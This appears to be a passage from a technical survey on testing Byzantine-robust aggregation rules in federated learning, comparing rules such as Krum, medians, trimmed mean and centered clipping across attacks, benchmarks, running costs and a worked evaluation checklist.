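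Under exact comparison, even tiny differences can stop training. DETOX replaces a group's vote with zero if no vector in the group has a majority. A reactive scheme would treat the differences as faults and might expel honest clients. The cyclic code's decoder identifies attackers by looking for nonzero values, but rounding makes almost every value nonzero.

The experiments largely avoided this issue. The clients in both the DETOX and ByzShield tests ran on a single type of cloud machine, and Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy made sure that honest clients returned exactly the same gradients. For other settings, they suggest grouping nearly equal vectors and using the largest group. Recovery would then no longer be exact, because attackers could shift the result by about the permitted rounding difference. But rounding differences are normally far smaller than gradient noise, so attackers could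 still shift the result much less than under most robust rules.

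## Testing robust aggregation rules

The proven error bounds allow only a loose ranking of the rules, because they contain large constants or omit them. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues note that an error "of order 1/√s" could be a hundred times 1/√s. Experiments measure accuracy directly, but only for one choice of clients, data, training method and attack, and a different choice often reverses the ranking.

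### Settings that reverse a ranking

*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) compared the plain average with eight robust rules on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Five of the 20 clients were Byzantine. The table shows test accuracy in per cent for pairs of runs that differ in one setting. IPM is inner product manipulation, and ε sets the length of the attackers' vectors.

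| Setting changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IPM strength, from ε = 0.5 to 100 (CIFAR-10, i.i.d., 50 local steps) | Trimmed mean 73.4, Krum 54.5 | Trimmed mean 61.1, Krum 72.3 |
| Local steps, from 1 to 50 (CIFAR-10, i.i.d., random noise) | Median 10.0, Krum 60.3 | Median 75.4, Krum 71.9 |
| Data, from i.i.d. to very different (MNIST, one step, IPM with ε = 0.5) | Median 90.7, Krum 88.6 | Median 15.6, Krum 52.3 |

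As in earlier tests, short reversed vectors do more harm to Krum, and long ones do more harm to coordinate-wise rules. After 50 local steps on i.i.d. data, honest updates point in almost the same direction. Single gradients vary so much that many pairs point more than 90 degrees apart, which makes malicious updates harder to distinguish from honest ones.

Batch size can determine whether a rule works. In a test with 19 clients and no attackers, Damaskinos and colleagues found that with batches of 250, the coordinate-wise median learned as fast per update as averaging, but with batches of 20 it never reached the same accuracy.

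The effect of momentum can depend on the number of attackers. Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022) used the benchmark suite *Blades* to train a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 60 clients under the attack from *A Little Is Enough* (ALIE). Applying momentum at the server after aggregation raised the trimmed mean's accuracy from 86.0% to 87.8% with 10% Byzantine clients, but lowered it from 66.7% to 41.3% with 20%. Client momentum raised accuracy in both cases, to 89.6% and 81.7%.

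Tuning probably explains why two studies disagree about centered clipping. In the 2023 study, its accuracy fell to about 10% or lower whenever attackers used IPM with ε = 100, which suggests that the clipping radius was too large to restrain long vectors. Malkani chose the radius on validation data, using 0.03 for two datasets and 1 for the third, and found that centered clipping offered the best overall trade-off in three medical collaborations. Centered clipping may therefore lose a comparison only because it was run with one default radius.

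The actual number of attackers and the number the server assumes are separate settings, and a report needs to give both. Tests typically make 20% to 40% of clients Byzantine. Li, Ngai and Voigt cite one group of researchers who estimate that attackers compromise only about 0.01% of clients in practice, and another who reply that attackers could add fake clients instead.

Differences in how rules rank can also be due to chance. In one of the 2023 settings, centered clipping reached 53.4% accuracy without attackers and 80.2% under IPM. An attack should not raise accuracy by 27 points, and the study does not report the spread of its accuracies. Malkani repeated most runs with 20 random seeds, which narrowed the 95% interval for average accuracy to less than one point in nearly every case.

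### Why random noise and flipped labels are weak tests

Random noise produces very long vectors. In the 2023 study, the noise had a mean and variance of 0.1 per coordinate, so a vector with a million coordinates would have a length of about 330. Rules based on distance exclude such vectors easily, so passing this test is weak evidence that a rule can withstand subtler attacks.

Failing a noise test is more informative than passing it, although the aggregation rule may not be the only cause of failure. In *Blades*, four of the six robust rules failed on Fashion-MNIST when only 10% of clients sent noise. The researchers found that the honest clients' gradients had exploded. Clipping the gradients and adding batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, made training stable.

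Training on flipped labels produces vectors of ordinary length, which do limited harm. On i.i.d. MNIST with 50 local steps, the plain average reached 97.7% accuracy under label flipping and 98.1% without attackers, so a score of 97.8% for a robust rule in the same test is almost no evidence of robustness. Fang and colleagues also found that label flipping had limited success against robust rules. The attack they designed against Krum raised that rule's error rate on MNIST from 11% to 75%.

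Sign flipping can be just as weak. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) uses it as the only attack and describes it as a strong test. Five of the 20 clients multiply their updates by −2 before sending them. If the honest updates are similar, the plain average is (15 − 10)/20, or a quarter, of an honest update. It still points in the right direction, and a higher learning rate would restore its length.

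Running the plain average under the same attack is a useful check, because only an attack that defeats averaging can show that a defence is worth having. ALIE often hurts robust rules more than averaging. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) introduces a method called FedTether and reports that it matched the undefended average under ALIE on CIFAR-10, with 56.6% accuracy when four of ten clients were Byzantine. The median reached 31.8% and Multi-Krum 14.8%. FedTether avoided the harm that the other rules suffered, but an undefended server would have done equally well.

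### The worst result over many attacks

An attacker will choose whichever attack works best, so the relevant score for a rule is its lowest, not its average. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the geometric median collapsed under bit-flipping, but at one level of heterogeneity its average score over six attacks was still 79%. Without bit-flipping, it would have looked like one of the safer rules.

The benchmark in *ByzFL*, an open-source Python library (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), records the highest test accuracy that the model reaches during training under each attack, and takes the lowest of these figures as the score. Using the highest accuracy overstates the performance of runs that peak early and then collapse.

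ByzFL can also tune two attacks, IPM and ALIE, to the rule being tested. In each round, it tries a range of attack strengths and uses the one that moves the rule's output farthest from the honest mean. In the running example, a test at a single strength could miss a failure of Multi-Krum with m = 6. Suppose the seventh client sends −ε times the honest mean. At ε = 0.5, a common choice in experiments, Multi-Krum excludes this vector and returns the honest mean exactly. At ε = 0.07, the attacker's score is 18.6, just below the honest vector (3, 3)'s score of 19. Multi-Krum then excludes (3, 3), and its output is 0.74 from the honest mean, compared with only 0.38 for the plain average.

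Even a tuned benchmark gives only an upper limit on a rule's worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack may exist. ByzFL searches over one number per attack and considers only the current round. *Blades* tested SignGuard, a rule that examines the proportion of positive and negative signs in each update. SignGuard withstood the standard forms of ALIE and a similar attack, but was vulnerable to versions adapted to its sign check.

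Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, argue that a server should not assume any particular attack. Attackers may split into groups that use different methods in the same round, or change methods between rounds. No existing defence in their case studies was safe in every scenario. They propose a server that chooses adaptively among several rules. They also present an attack of their own that increases the damage by a further 5% to 15%.

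Overall accuracy can hide some kinds of damage. In Malkani's heart disease data, a version of ALIE was the mildest attack on average. Under that attack, accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital barely changed with plain averaging but fell by 9.5 points with the coordinate-wise median. *LiBRA* (2026) tests defences against backdoors, where accuracy matters less than how often the model misclassifies triggered inputs as the attacker wants. Across eleven configurations, the median accuracy of its selection rules ranged from 71.4% to 81.6%, compared with 82.2% for undefended averaging, so ranking by accuracy alone would have favoured no defence.

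### What the systematic comparisons found

The three broadest comparisons differ in design. The counts of robust rules leave out plain averaging.

| Source | Clients | Byzantine clients | Robust rules | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Ngai and Voigt | 20 | 25% in the main tests | 8 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 |
| *Blades* | 30 or 60 | 0% to 40% | 6 | Phone motion sensors, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 |
| Malkani | 4 or 6 | 1 or 2 clients | 7 | Heart disease, breast cancer, skin lesions |

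Li, Ngai and Voigt concluded that no rule was effective in all cases. Some rules failed even without an attack when clients had very different data. On CIFAR-10 with one gradient per round, Krum and the coordinate-wise median both scored 10%, the same as guessing, while plain averaging reached 81%. The researchers' own rule, ClippedClustering, did best in most i.i.d. tests. It shortens long updates, groups clients by the direction of their updates and averages the largest group.

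*Blades* covers about 1,500 runs. Newer rules that combine several techniques (ClippedClustering, SignGuard and DnC) generally withstood more attacks than the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median. But the original tests of DnC and SignGuard used only one gradient per round. With 20 local steps on Fashion-MNIST, DnC failed when just 5% of clients flipped signs. ClippedClustering's three inventors also co-wrote *Blades*, so its good results there are not independent evidence.

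In both studies every client takes part in every round, so there is no risk of sampling too many attackers. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* includes a test in which 15 of 50 clients are Byzantine and the server samples 20 clients per round. Multi-Krum scored 22.5% in this test, with a standard deviation of 13.8 points. A uniform sample would exceed Multi-Krum's limit of eight Byzantine clients in about 6% of rounds.

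Malkani's 54,214 runs include a control that the other two comparisons lack. When a hospital turns malicious, the model is attacked and also loses that hospital's honest data, so Malkani trained each model again without the hospital to separate the two effects. When the largest skin centre attacked, the unweighted median lost 11.3 points, of which 7.5 came from the missing data and 3.8 from the attack. Without the control, the median would have appeared about three times as vulnerable to the attack as it was. Malkani also found that the usual ALIE formula gives a shift of zero with four or six clients and one attacker, so a rule could appear to withstand ALIE when no attack had taken place.

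Researchers who introduce a method usually compare it with rivals they ran themselves. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, present FedLAW, in which the server learns a weight for each client along with the model. They report that it consistently outperformed existing methods across five attacks and two datasets. One of their MNIST comparisons includes Bulyan and has 200 clients, 80 of them Byzantine. Bulyan tolerates at most 49 Byzantine clients among 200, so a poor result there is not evidence of how it performs within its limits. FedLAW also needs two exchanges with the clients per update, so a comparison by number of updates favours it. Parsa and colleagues also compared the methods by number of exchanges, and FedLAW still did better.

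### Running time and model size

Damaskinos and colleagues measured how much robust aggregation slows training, using 19 clients, no attackers and a network of 1.75 million parameters. They configured the server to tolerate four attackers. Unmodified TensorFlow took 189 seconds to reach half of its final accuracy on CIFAR-10. Given the overheads of 19% and 43% reported earlier, Multi-Krum took about 225 seconds and Bulyan about 270. Plain averaging in their system was 7% slower than TensorFlow, so the robust rules account for only part of the delay.

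Aggregation took up 27% of the running time with Multi-Krum, 35% with the coordinate-wise median and 52% with Bulyan. The median took a larger share than Multi-Krum despite its lower theoretical complexity, probably because the implementation matters more with so few clients, and the Multi-Krum implementation ran heavily in parallel. With up to six clients, all the TensorFlow-based systems processed data equally fast. Their speeds diverged as more clients were added, but less so for ResNet50, a larger network whose gradients take much longer to compute. Multi-Krum and Bulyan ran faster per round when set to tolerate more attackers (a higher f), so a fair comparison of speed has to keep f fixed.

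Multi-Krum and Bulyan would compute 105 times as many distances with 190 clients as with 19. Larger models also need more storage for the received vectors. At 32-bit precision, 19 vectors take up 133 MB for the network above and 7.6 TB for a model with 100 billion parameters.

The systematic comparisons described here test only small models, including a two-layer network, a small image transformer, a ten-layer residual network and linear models on medical data. González and colleagues note that current models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of parameters, at least 50,000 times as many as the network in the timing tests. Nearly all the test tasks are classification with a few categories. Good results in these comparisons are weak evidence that a rule will work for training a large language model, where the noise may have heavier tails and an attacker can hide a larger error in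 a single coordinate.

### A checklist, worked on one table

The table below summarises the 2023 results for CIFAR-10 with i.i.d. data and 50 local steps. It gives the percentage accuracy without attackers, then the average and lowest accuracy across six attacks: IPM at two strengths, sign flipping, label flipping, ALIE and random noise.

| Rule | No attack | Average | Lowest | Attack with lowest result |
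|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 80.2 | 42.3 | 10.0 | IPM (ε = 100), sign flipping, noise |
| Krum | 72.0 | 69.5 | 54.5 | IPM (ε = 0.5) |
| Geometric median | 72.9 | 58.5 | 10.0 | Sign flipping |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.7 | 72.5 | 65.0 | IPM (ε = 100) |
| Trimmed mean | 80.8 | 71.4 | 61.1 | IPM (ε = 100) |
| Centered clipping | 80.0 | 45.1 | 10.0 | IPM (ε = 100), sign flipping |
| ClippedClustering | 79.7 | 75.8 | 63.1 | Label flipping |

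1. Is the number of attackers within each rule's limit? Yes. Five of 20 is allowed for Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean, though it exceeds the 10% that the proof for centered clipping covers.
2. What does the rule cost when nobody attacks? Krum and the geometric median lose 7 to 8 points, and the others less than one.
3. Do the attacks defeat plain averaging? Three of them do. Under ALIE it still reaches 78.1%, more than Krum or either median.
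4. Which rule has the best worst result? The coordinate-wise median, although ClippedClustering has the higher average. ClippedClustering's weak point is label flipping, where it scores below the plain average (69.5%), so even a weak attack belongs in the set.
5. Did anyone design an attack against the rule? Li, Ngai and Voigt did so only for ClippedClustering, and those results are not in the table. The other rules might do worse against attacks designed for them.
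6. Does the ranking survive a change of setting? No. With one gradient per round, no rule's lowest score exceeds 23%, and with very different client data none exceeds 25%.
7. Are the differences larger than chance? The table has no measure of spread, so the two points between the median and ClippedClustering mean little. The geometric median's 10.0% under sign flipping also looks suspicious, because a weighted version of the same rule scored 71.4%.
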